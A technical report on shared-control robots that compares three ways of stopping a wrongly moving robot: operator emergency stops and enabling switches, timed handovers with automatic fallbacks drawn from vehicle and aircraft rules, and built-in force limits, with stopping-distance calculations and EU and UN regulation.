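# Human Reaction Time and Operator Override in Shared-Control Robots

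## Shared control and the time between a fault and a stop

In shared control, a person's commands and a controller's commands together determine a robot's motion. Designers use it when the person's interface is too simple for the machine, as when a two-axis joystick has to steer an arm with seven joints, and when a mistake would be dangerous. In a related arrangement, supervision, a person watches an automatic system without steering it and must step in when it fails. In both arrangements, the safety plan often makes the person responsible for stopping the robot if it moves wrongly. That plan works only if the person reacts, the stop signal arrives and the brakes halt the robot before the wrong movement hurts someone.

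In March 2026, a humanoid robot was dancing at a film promotion in a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in San Jose, California, when its arms began to overturn tableware and scatter utensils across the diners' tables. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes a video in which one employee tries to hold the robot while she searches her phone, apparently for the app that controls it. Infostart's *Megőrült egy éttermi robot, törte-zúzta a tányérokat* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that three employees had to restrain the robot while ducking its arms. Nobody was hurt. The company denied any malfunction and said that the robot had been standing closer to diners than usual. Whether or not the controller was at fault, the staff wanted to stop the robot and for some time had no way to do so.

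### Commands, authority and responsibility

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) breaks a common form of shared control into two steps. The system first estimates what the person is trying to do (intent detection), then blends the person's input with an assistive action computed for that estimate (arbitration). A simpler form, the virtual fixture, adds artificial forces to the robot's response to input, much as a ruler guides a pencil. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) quotes a narrower definition of shared control from Abbink and colleagues, which covers only dynamic tasks that either the human or the robot could do alone under ideal circumstances.

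In shared control, the person and the robot both contribute to the motion, so neither fully determines it. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) makes this point about the whole closed loop of human, robot and task. A fault can therefore occur even when every motor and sensor works as intended. If the system's model of the person is wrong, the assistance may come at the wrong moment or push too hard. If its estimate of the user's goal is wrong, a robot arm will move smoothly towards the wrong cup. The user then has to notice that the motion is not the one she asked for while her own hand is contributing to it, which is presumably harder than noticing that a stationary machine has started to move.

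Authority is the power to determine what the actuator (the motor or other device that moves the robot) does at a given moment, regardless of who is formally responsible. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, uses the related term "intervention authority" for who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. During a fault, a supervisor with a stop button has intervention authority throughout, but she has authority over the actuator only once her signal reaches it.

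The quick-start guide for the UR10, an industrial arm with a reach of 1.3 m, tells first-time users to "Stand clear, hold on to the emergency stop button and press 'Play'" (Universal Robots, 2015). From that moment, the user is responsible for stopping the arm. If it swings the wrong way, she is still responsible, but the controller determines its motion until she has seen the swing, pressed the button and the stop has taken effect.

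An operator override is a human action that replaces or halts the controller's command: pressing a stop button, releasing a switch, or giving a counter-command. In shared control, a counter-command such as pushing the joystick the other way overrides the controller only if the arbitration rule lets the person's input prevail. If the rule blends the two inputs, the push reduces the wrong movement but may not end it. An emergency stop, which a person starts with a single deliberate action, avoids this ambiguity.

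### The parts of the interval

The fault-to-stop time is the whole interval from the start of a wrong motion until the machine is at rest. It has five parts:

fault-to-stop time = perceiving + deciding + moving the hand + signal delay + braking

The human response consists of perceiving, deciding and moving the hand. Perceiving lasts from the start of the wrong motion until the person notices it. Deciding includes judging that the motion is wrong and choosing what to do. Moving the hand includes finding the control, which is where the restaurant staff lost their time, and ends when the button is down or the switch is released. The length of each part depends heavily on what the person was doing beforehand. Someone with a hand on the button has a different task from someone who must first resume manual control.

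Signal delay is the time from the completed human action until the robot starts to slow down. Within a modern controller, it can be very short. The robot manual *Safe Stopping Distance* gives a delay of about 7.1 ms between a detected error and the start of deceleration, though an input filter may add to this. Braking takes up the rest of the time until the robot stops, and robot makers publish this last part as "stopping time". Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* measures it from the emergency stop or the opening of a safeguard, and the *i4L Robots with EtherCAT User's Manual* measures it from the start of the stop signal to the end of all motion. These figures don't include the time an operator takes to react and trigger the stop.

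The central condition is that an override protects only if the fault-to-stop time is shorter than the time to harm, meaning the time in which the wrong motion, left alone, would injure someone. A numerical example gives a sense of scale. The values are illustrative. Suppose that the human response takes 0.5 s, the signal 0.02 s, and the brakes bring the tool uniformly to rest in 0.2 s, so that the fault-to-stop time is 0.72 s. During the response and the signal delay the tool moves at its full speed *v*; during uniform braking its average speed is half of that. The distance travelled is therefore

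*d* = *v* × (0.5 + 0.02) + ½ × *v* × 0.2 = 0.62 × *v*

with *d* in metres and *v* in metres per second. At 1 m/s the tool travels 0.62 m, about the length of an arm. At 0.25 m/s it travels about 0.16 m. Of the 0.62 m, the person accounts for 0.50 m, the brakes for 0.10 m and the signal for 0.02 m, so brakes twice as good would save 5 cm. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), which deals with automatic stops, separates the contributions in the same way, with one term for the distance covered while the robot system reacts and another for its stopping distance, and also uses half the maximum speed for the braking phase.

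Comparing times is slightly conservative, since a braking tool slows down before it stops. With a gap of 0.65 m, a tool moving at 1 m/s would strike after 0.65 s if nobody intervened. That is less than the 0.72 s needed to stop it, yet the tool would come to rest 3 cm short. Where the geometry is known, comparing the stopping distance with the gap is more accurate. Both tests treat any contact as harmful, which is too strict because a soft touch may do no harm. This is also the argument for limiting contact force.

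In this report, an actuator is fast if, in the task it is doing, it can cause harm in less than the fault-to-stop time of the person supervising it. The tool moving at 0.25 m/s, which most people would call slow for a robot, is fast when it is 10 cm from someone's face, as a feeding or shaving aid might be, because it arrives after 0.4 s, well before the person can have stopped it. The tool at 1 m/s with two metres of free space ahead of it is not fast. The restaurant company's explanation, that the robot stood closer to diners than usual, fits this definition, since moving a robot closer to people can make the same dance fast without any change in its speed. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current international standard for industrial robots, similarly avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be verified as collaborative.

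### How a robot stops

Pressing a stop button can trigger different sequences in a machine. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the machine's motion and power.

In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts power to the actuators. This stop is uncontrolled. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. Friction brakes have to engage the moment the power is cut because, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* points out, the joints keep turning by inertia. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered while they bring the arm to rest along its path, and the power is cut once the arm is still. In a category 2 stop, the arm stops in the same controlled way, but the power stays on.

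Gao and colleagues report that the 2016 edition of the standard generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, with an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the system monitors the standstill. Category 0 has the advantage of relying least on components that may just have failed. A controlled stop needs working drives and some working control, so when the controller caused the wrong motion, it matters how much of the controller the stop relies on.

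A robot can sometimes stop faster under power than when its power is cut. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2022 study of camera-based stopping, tested a vision system that ordered an arm to hold its last position whenever a worker entered a high-risk zone. In each of two tests, the average time to a standstill across 20 such entries was below 85.8 ms, the calculated worst-case time to a collision. The reference value for a stop by disconnecting the power was 400 ms, though this compares measured averages with a reference figure. The averages show that a powered stop can be very short, but they do not support the paper's claim that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time, because individual stops can take longer than the average.

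Cutting the power to some machines creates a hazard. A gripper may drop its load, and a walking robot will fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work cell whose emergency stop commands the humanoid to halt while standing, with enough power to keep its balance. The cell's designers classify this stop only tentatively as category 1 because they had not verified whether and when the robot removes the power. They also found no machinery standard that governs how a legged robot stops. The safe state, which is the condition a machine should enter after a failure, is usually standstill for a fixed arm, but a humanoid must also stay upright, which requires a working balance controller.

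Braking time also varies within a single robot, for reasons that basic mechanics makes plain. If a joint turns at angular speed ω, the moving parts have inertia *I* about it, and the brake supplies a constant torque τ, the joint needs a time *I*ω/τ to stop and turns through an angle *I*ω²/2τ on the way. Twice the speed therefore means twice the time and four times the distance. Load and posture enter through the inertia, since a mass *m* at a distance *r* from the joint adds *mr*². A payload of 10 kg adds about 17 kg·m² at a reach of 1.3 m but only about 4 kg·m² when the arm is folded to half that length. When the arm is moving downwards, gravity works against the brake as well. (The example above kept the braking time at 0.2 s for both speeds. With equal deceleration the slower tool would stop in 0.05 s and travel 0.14 m instead of 0.16 m, a small gain, since the human response takes up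 most of the distance.)

Manufacturers therefore test under a range of conditions. Epson plots stopping time and distance at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of speed, payload and arm extension, with one axis moving at a time. Universal Robots gives category 0 figures for the UR10 at full speed, full extension and its maximum payload of 10 kg, and the manual *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance* does the same for an arm with a 6 kg maximum payload.

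| Joint | Universal Robots, UR10: time | UR10: angle | *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, 6 kg arm: time | 6 kg arm: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 750 ms | 0.98 rad | 210 ms | 0.21 rad |
| Shoulder | 240 ms | 0.35 rad | 500 ms | 0.60 rad |
| Elbow | 280 ms | 0.38 rad | 350 ms | 0.21 rad |

The base is the slowest joint to stop on one arm and the quickest on the other, so one robot's stopping time is a poor guide to another's. At the UR10's full reach, a rotation of 0.98 rad carries the end of the arm about 1.27 m after the stop is triggered, twice the distance in the worked example. Here the brakes alone take longer than the half second allowed for the person. These figures are for worst-case settings, and the UR10's emergency stop is a category 1 function, so the table does not show how long the arm takes to stop after someone presses the button.

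Users can shorten a robot's stops by lowering its speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists the safety presets of a later model, the UR10e. The least restrictive preset allows a tool speed of 5 m/s and limits stopping to 1 s and 2 m. A stricter one allows 0.75 m/s and limits stopping to 300 ms and 0.3 m. The 2025 ISO standard treats limiting stopping time and limiting stopping distance as safety functions in their own right, and has a binding annex on how to measure both.

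### What should stop the robot

There are three views on what should stop a fast robot. The first relies on the operator, who has a stop button or an enabling switch (a hand-held switch that permits motion only in its middle position) and can recognise a wrong movement that no designer foresaw. The second relies on a timed handover, in which the system asks the operator to take over and an automatic fallback acts if she has not done so in time. Gao and colleagues state that the handover delay must have a bound, and that the robot needs a safe way of waiting if the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. The third relies on local limits within the robot, which are bounds on force, speed, position or energy that the hardware or low-level controller enforces without waiting for anyone.

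They disagree on four questions: how fast people react to a sudden robot movement, how long people need to resume control after watching, who holds authority in the meantime, and what local limits miss and what drawbacks they have.

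## The case for the operator as the last safeguard

The main argument for relying on the operator is that she judges a motion by its purpose, so she can catch failures that no designer provided a sensor for. A robot's built-in limits act only on the quantities it measures. If an assistive arm with force and speed limits misjudges where a cup is and pours hot tea onto the table, it meets no resistance and stays within its permitted speed, so it keeps pouring until the pot is empty. An operator watching the arm would stop it at once because she knows the tea was meant to go in the cup.

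Sometimes a robot has to stop although nothing has failed. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, separates a fault from the withdrawal of authorisation and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, a man who lets a robot arm shave him may change his mind. Even if the razor is in the right place and moving slowly enough, it has to stop because he no longer wants it there, and no limit on force or speed can replace his decision.

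The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* describes a forklift with an AI system that detects imminent collisions and brakes. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes a few metres short of him. The example is invented, so it does not show how often real drivers manage this, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A driver's eyes and an AI detector tend to fail for different reasons, so they are less likely to fail together, at least while the driver keeps watching as if the detector were not there.

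A person can also answer for the decision. After an accident or a needless stop that ruined a batch, an investigator can ask the operator what she saw and why she acted. The forklift article, however, places accountability with the companies that design, manufacture and deploy the machine, not with workers. The two positions are compatible if the operator answers only for what she had time to do. It would be unfair to blame her for a blow that lands 0.4 s after the arm starts to swing.

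Finally, the people who set the limits make mistakes. ISO's 2025 robot standard has separate clauses on entering the payload and the tool centre point, which is the point on the tool that the controller uses in its calculations. If an installer leaves that point at the flange, the plate that carries the tool, the controller limits the speed of the flange instead of the tool tip. If the flange is 0.1 m from a wrist joint and the tip of a long tool is 0.5 m from it, the tip moves at 1,250 mm/s when the joint turns and the flange moves at a permitted 250 mm/s. The controller detects no violation, but someone standing beside the tool can see that it is moving too fast.

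### The emergency stop and the enabling switch

The usual emergency stop is a red, mushroom-shaped push button on a yellow background. Current flows through its contacts until someone presses it, so a cut cable has the same effect as a push. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart mechanically, even if they have stuck together. A safety relay or safety controller, separate from the program that plans the motion, detects the interruption and starts a category 0 or category 1 stop. The button latches until somebody twists or pulls it out, and even then the robot stays still until it receives a new start command. Without the latch, a colleague who had not seen the danger could set the arm moving while someone was still beside it.

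A European Commission paper (2015) on the design of stop buttons does not specify where to put them, because the right place depends on the size of the machine, the number of operators and the location of the danger zones. Placement still matters a great deal, because the time an operator takes to reach the button is part of the fault-to-stop time.

An enabling switch removes the reach. It is usually part of the teach pendant, the hand-held unit with which a person programs and moves a robot, and it has three positions:

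1. With no pressure on it, the switch is off and the robot cannot move.
2. A light squeeze brings the switch to its middle position, which permits motion. The robot still moves only if the operator also gives a motion command, typically by holding down another key.
3. A hard squeeze pushes the switch past a noticeable resistance and turns it off again. As the hand then relaxes, the switch passes back through the middle without permitting motion, so clenching and letting go produces a single stop and no restart.

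The switch has a third position because some frightened people drop what they are holding and others clutch it. An older two-position switch stops the robot only on release, so the robot keeps running if the person clutches the switch. A three-position switch stops the robot in either case.

In both cases the operator's fingers are already on the control and have only a few millimetres to move. If reaching for a button would have taken 0.3 s (an illustrative value), the switch reduces tool travel by 30 cm at 1 m/s and by 7.5 cm at 250 mm/s. It may also shorten the time spent deciding, since a startled person can clench her hand before she has worked out what is wrong.

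An enabling switch gives this advantage only to someone who is holding it, so it is suited to manual operation. When a robot runs automatically, its supervisor normally has no switch in her hand. The switch could also suit shared control, where the user often already has a hand on a joystick. But many users of assistive arms have limited hand function, and a switch that needs a steady, moderate squeeze may exclude the people who need the arm. The ISO standard that covers the enabling function does not settle what these users should have instead. It excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer robots, and service robots in places open to the public, so it covers neither a feeding aid nor the dancing robot in the restaurant.

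### Slowing the robot until a person can stop it

Operators have to do some work within the robot's reach. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, studied a company that used three robots to weld steel frames for computer cabinets. Its two robot operators worked close to the arm to clean the welding tip about 30 times a day. To reprogram the welding points, an operator stood 10 to 20 inches (about 25 to 50 cm) from the nozzle. The operator was close to being the only safeguard, because the workplace had no safety gates, pressure-sensitive floor mats or lockout procedure, and the painted outline of the robot's range had faded from the floor.

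People cannot be made to react much faster, so the standards of the time called for robots to move slowly during such work. The American robot standard of 1986 required every robot to have a slow speed at which no part moved faster than 250 mm/s, and ISO proposed the same limit. Helander and Karwan explain that at this speed the operator should be able to perceive a movement and react in time to stop the arm before it injures anyone.

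In the earlier worked example, the arm's stopping distance was about 14 cm at 250 mm/s and 62 cm at 1 m/s. An operator 10 inches (25 cm) from the nozzle would therefore have more than 10 cm to spare at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the arm would hit her even if she were 20 inches (51 cm) away.

The 250 mm/s limit is less well supported than the principle. Helander and Karwan call it "clearly arbitrary" and add that members of the American committee recognised this. A draft standard from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, set a limit of 6 inches per second. Japanese guidance recommended that a robot switch automatically to at most 14 cm/s for teaching, and that it never exceed 50 cm/s even if the operator changed the setting. The 14 cm/s limit was based on an experiment on how fast people release a button. The table shows how long the nozzle would take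 to reach the operator in the welding plant at each speed.

| Limit in the 1980s | Speed | Time to cover 10 inches | Time to cover 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese guidance, highest setting | 500 mm/s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| American standard and ISO proposal | 250 mm/s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Underwriters Laboratories draft | 152 mm/s | 1.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Japanese guidance, automatic setting | 140 mm/s | 1.8 s | 3.6 s |

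An operator standing at the nearer position who needs 1.5 s to respond would be hit by a robot moving at 250 mm/s, but not by one moving at 140 mm/s. The usual limit for manual operation is still 250 mm/s. Whether that is low enough depends on how slow the slower responses are and how close people actually stand.

The American standard also required the speed of any axis to stay within 25 cm/s even after any single, reasonably foreseeable malfunction. Without this condition, the fault that started a wrong movement might also disable the speed limit, and the operator would face an arm at full speed from ten inches away. So even in the setting where an operator override is most likely to work, it depends on a speed limit that the robot enforces without her.

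### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for this, so it gives no figure to test a robot against, though one can argue that oversight which always comes too late is not effective.

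These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law.

The Omnibus also made a larger change for most robots by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act's annexes to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply, not including Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French occupational risk body, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

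The Social Europe article calls the time until then a two-year limbo for machinery. That is somewhat overstated, since the AI Act's last rules were originally not due until August 2027. In the meantime, manufacturers may show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI by following standards written for the AI Act. This option is still narrow, because only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated.

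It is less clear which shared-control systems will count as high-risk. The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by its purpose, and its preamble excludes functions that only assist the user. Software that helps a joystick user steer an arm would seem to fall outside this definition. But the definition also includes components whose malfunction endangers health or safety, and this software fits because it can push an arm into someone's face. Medical devices stay under the AI Act itself, so Article 14 may apply directly to an assistive arm sold as a medical device if the model comes onto the market, or its design changes significantly, after the rules take effect.

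The duty to fit an emergency stop does not depend on AI. It already exists under the outgoing Machinery Directive, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, continues it from 20 January 2027. (IBF Solutions explains that a corrigendum changed the original date of 14 January.) Machinery must have one or more emergency stop devices that people can see, recognise and reach quickly, and the function must be available in every operating mode. The exceptions are portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand, and machines on which the device would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

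The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These two demands can conflict when a robot is holding a heavy load or balancing on two legs. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers withdraw a robot's authorisation at random points during its task and compare its response with the exit they have approved. This test would show whether a stop that is safe at the start of a lift is also safe halfway through.

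### The ranking of protective measures

The main objection to this view comes from the machinery standards. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment and risk reduction for machines, designers must first remove hazards or reduce risks through the design itself, for instance with a lighter arm or a weaker motor. For the risks that remain, they add safeguards such as fences and light curtains, along with complementary measures, which include the emergency stop. Warnings and instructions come last. This order favors the more reliable measures, because a weak motor stays weak whatever anyone does, while a safeguard can fail or someone can bypass it, and people do not always follow instructions.

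ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows an emergency stop to complement other protection but not to replace it. The Machinery Regulation contains the same rule. Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements*, which reproduces the regulation's annex, shows that the regulation's principles of safe design apply to partly completed machinery in all cases. ISO puts a bare robot arm in this category, so its manufacturer cannot rely on the operator's emergency stop to make up for a dangerous design.

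This objection is decisive if "last safeguard" means one that makes the others unnecessary. Defenders of the operator can reply that a safeguard that complements the others is still required. ISO 12100 sets the order in which a designer must try safety measures, but she must still take the later steps if risk remains after the earlier ones. A manufacturer with an excellent fence must still fit the button unless one of the two exceptions applies, because the button also protects against dangers that nobody foresaw.

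A late stop can still be useful because many faults do their damage over time. In the Haidilao restaurant, no stop button could have saved the first plate, but one within reach would have saved the later ones. A late stop can also limit the harm from an arm that has caught a sleeve and keeps pulling, or one that repeats a wrong movement in every cycle. It doesn't help with a single fast blow, since the harm is complete before the person has acted.

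If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, pressing the emergency stop keeps the arm from pushing harder, but the brakes may then hold the arm in place and keep the hand pinned. ISO's robot standard therefore has a separate clause on moving the arm without drive power, so that people can free anyone who is trapped.

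## The case for a timed handover with an automatic fallback

An operator who has to catch a sudden fault by hand usually has too little time. A timed handover gives her more because the machine requests help before it reaches its limits. If she does not respond, it acts by itself. Supporters argue that a person can take over well with enough warning and contributes most when the problem needs judgement.

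A typical handover has five steps:

1. The system detects that it is nearing a limit, such as the end of the area it has mapped or a sensor losing its view.
2. It issues a request to take over, usually with a light and a sound.
3. It keeps control for a set period, the time budget.
4. It checks whether the person has responded.
5. If she has not, it carries out a fallback manoeuvre that brings the machine to a safe state.

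The time budget has to be longer than the takeover time of nearly everyone who might be supervising, including the slow and the distracted. It also has to fit into the time that the machine has left:

notice ≥ time budget + duration of the fallback

Notice here means the time between the handover request and the point where the robot can no longer operate safely. If a robot gives 15 s of notice and needs 5 s to stop, its supervisor has at most 10 s to take over. To give the supervisor longer, the designer has to make the robot detect that point from further away or move more slowly.

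### Automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this scheme to cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves within a motorway lane. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The current amendments, in force since January 2023, allow up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including its own failures.

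The regulation calls the request a transition demand. If the system knows of the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. For something unforeseen, such as roadworks or bad weather, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The driver sees a light and hears or feels a second signal, and any film or game on the car's own display stops. After 4 s at the latest, the warning must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The car keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the traffic requires it.

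If the driver still has not taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 s after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s², and stops the car in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. If she does not, she can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

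The 10 s minimum gives the driver time to take over before the fallback starts, and the rule sets no maximum. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 m in 10 s and another 160 m while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand has to come at least 520 m before a motorway exit. At 60 km/h, 200 m would be enough.

Before the system accepts a hand on the steering wheel as a response to the demand, it must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road. Even before any demand, it must keep checking that she is available by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 s. If it finds fewer, it warns her, and if the warning goes on for 15 s it must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after a successful check could therefore sleep for 30 s before the warning starts, 15 s during it and 10 s during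 the demand. Even if the fallback then starts at the earliest permitted moment, the car has driven for 55 s with nobody able to take over. At 130 km/h it covers almost 2 km in that time, and the handover is safe only because the car can drive that distance by itself.

### When there is no time to ask

The time budget does not apply if a crash is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, either swerving or braking, as hard as the car can if necessary. If the driver tries to switch the system off, it may delay doing so until the danger has passed.

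The rule for a slower car cutting into the lane shows how short these intervals are. Provided that the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the calculation for the robot arm's stopping distance again, expressed as a time: the first term covers braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 s leaves room for a delay before the brakes act. For a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 s. A transition demand at that point would leave the driver about a tenth of the time she gets in a normal handover.

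The system may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, without waiting for the driver to take over, if the car has a severe failure such as the loss of its power supply, a tyre or an essential control unit. This exception matters for robots because a machine that has just failed may be unable to hold a steady course for another 10 s while the operator responds.

### Newer rules

Later amendments to Regulation 157 appear to have left the 10 s rule in place. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks amendments, describes four supplements to the current series. They cover topics such as data records for lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and none of the descriptions mentions the time before the fallback.

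The UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that, of the two parallel texts, one is a template that each country decides whether to adopt and the other binds the countries that apply it. The binding text is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

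AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, says the new rules distinguish driving features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe condition if the user does not respond. A feature without a fallback user has only the automatic fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, says both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location, so having a person in the driving seat would not justify a worse fallback.

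The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This approach suits a time budget because the right length depends on the speed, the sensors and what the person is doing, but it also makes a bad budget harder to spot. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objects that comparing the vehicle with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also wants crash reports to record whether the system had requested a takeover or begun its fallback, which would show how often handovers fail.

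Regulation 157 will remain, though its scope may shrink. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026, has a similar fallback. It requires a minimum risk manoeuvre when the fallback user fails to take over, and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

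### Recovery at the last possible moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, has no time budget of this kind. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the system takes control only when waiting any longer would make a crash unavoidable.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. As long as the path clears the terrain by that margin, the system does nothing, however steep the dive. When it no longer does, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the acceleration of gravity. Markers on the pilot's display move towards each other as this moment approaches, so an alert pilot can recover first. The pilot can also override the system.

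Simple mechanics shows how late the intervention can be. An aircraft that flies at speed *v* in a dive of angle γ and pulls up at *n* times gravity (*g*) loses a height of roughly

*h* = *v*² (1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1) *g*)

before it is level. At 200 m/s, in a 30-degree dive and with *n* = 5, that is about 140 m, to which a real system must add the height lost while rolling upright and the safety margin. Every extra second for the pilot to respond would cost another 100 m. A system that reserved 10 s for her, as Regulation 157 does for drivers, would have to interrupt this dive more than a kilometre above the ground, in the middle of manoeuvres that fighter pilots perform deliberately.

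Its developers feared such interruptions because pilots who experience them may switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 entered a supersonic dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he could not respond. The aircraft's automatic recovery system pulled it up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. The Air Force released the video from the cockpit display and credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Counting each save requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, which is easy when he was unconscious but less certain when he was only disoriented.

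### Which robots fit the scheme

Driving and flying do not provide data on robots, but the structure of the two schemes can be tested on a robot arm. A timed handover requires a failure that comes with a warning and a machine that stays safe for all the time the operator is given to take over. A sudden wrong movement a few centimetres from a person meets neither condition.

The controller of an arm that is moving towards the wrong cup has no reason to issue a request, because by its own estimate everything is going well. If a faulty position sensor makes the arm swing, the controller may notice, but the component that would have to keep the arm safe during the budget is the one that has just failed. And even with perfect detection, there may be hardly any time to hand over. If the arm can still stop by itself, the longest possible budget is

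time budget = (gap − stopping distance) / speed

where the stopping distance now contains no human response. The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Case | Speed | Gap when the system detects the problem | Automatic stopping distance | Longest time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot nearing a blocked door | 0.5 m/s | 8 m | 0.25 m | 15.5 s |
| Powered wheelchair nearing a kerb | 1.5 m/s | 6 m | 1.1 m | 3.3 s |
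| Feeding arm near a face | 0.25 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.01 m | 0.36 s |

The delivery robot could give a remote supervisor more time than Regulation 157 guarantees a driver. The wheelchair's 3.3 s might be enough for a user who is already steering, but probably not for one who has been reading. For the feeding arm, a takeover request would only delay the stop. Once the designer removes the request, only an automatic limit in the robot remains, so for fast actuators the second view on what should stop a robot becomes the same as the third.

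The aircraft system seems closer to what an arm needs, since it also acts within a very short time. But it protects against a failing pilot and depends on working flight controls, whereas in a supervised robot the controller may be at fault. An equivalent for arms would need a monitor whose sensors and software are separate from the motion controller's. The aircraft also has a reliable map of fixed terrain and can escape upwards, where the air is usually clear. An arm works next to people who move, and pulling back from one person may drive its elbow into another. The idea fits best where the user steers the arm and the obstacle is fixed, as when someone with a tremor guides a gripper towards a table. The system can then leave the motion to her until the last moment it can still stop the gripper in time.

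Slow mobile robots can also stop more safely than cars. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, so under Regulation 157 it keeps moving while the driver gets ready to take over. A delivery robot in a corridor can usually stop before asking for help, and the supervisor can then take as long as she likes. A balancing robot, however, has to keep balancing while it waits. Stopping also delays the robot's work, and if it stops at every doubt, its owner may be tempted to make it less cautious. A time budget is therefore most useful where the robot can detect the problem in advance and an unnecessary stop would be disruptive, for instance because it would block a hospital lift.

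Planned handovers can work even with a robotic arm. A feeding arm could bring the cup to a point 30 cm from the user's mouth, stop there, and continue only when she moves the joystick. If she did not respond within a minute, it would put the cup back on the table. She would know when her turn had come, and the arm would be at rest while she decided. But this arrangement protects her only at the handover, and she would get no warning if the arm lurched forward during the last 30 cm.

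## The case for limiting contact force in the robot

Neither a stop button nor a handover helps when a feeding arm lurches over the last few centimetres. Supporters of the third view of what should stop a fast robot accept that such an arm will sometimes touch someone. They want a robot that cannot strike or squeeze hard enough to injure a person, whatever the user commands and whatever path the software plans.

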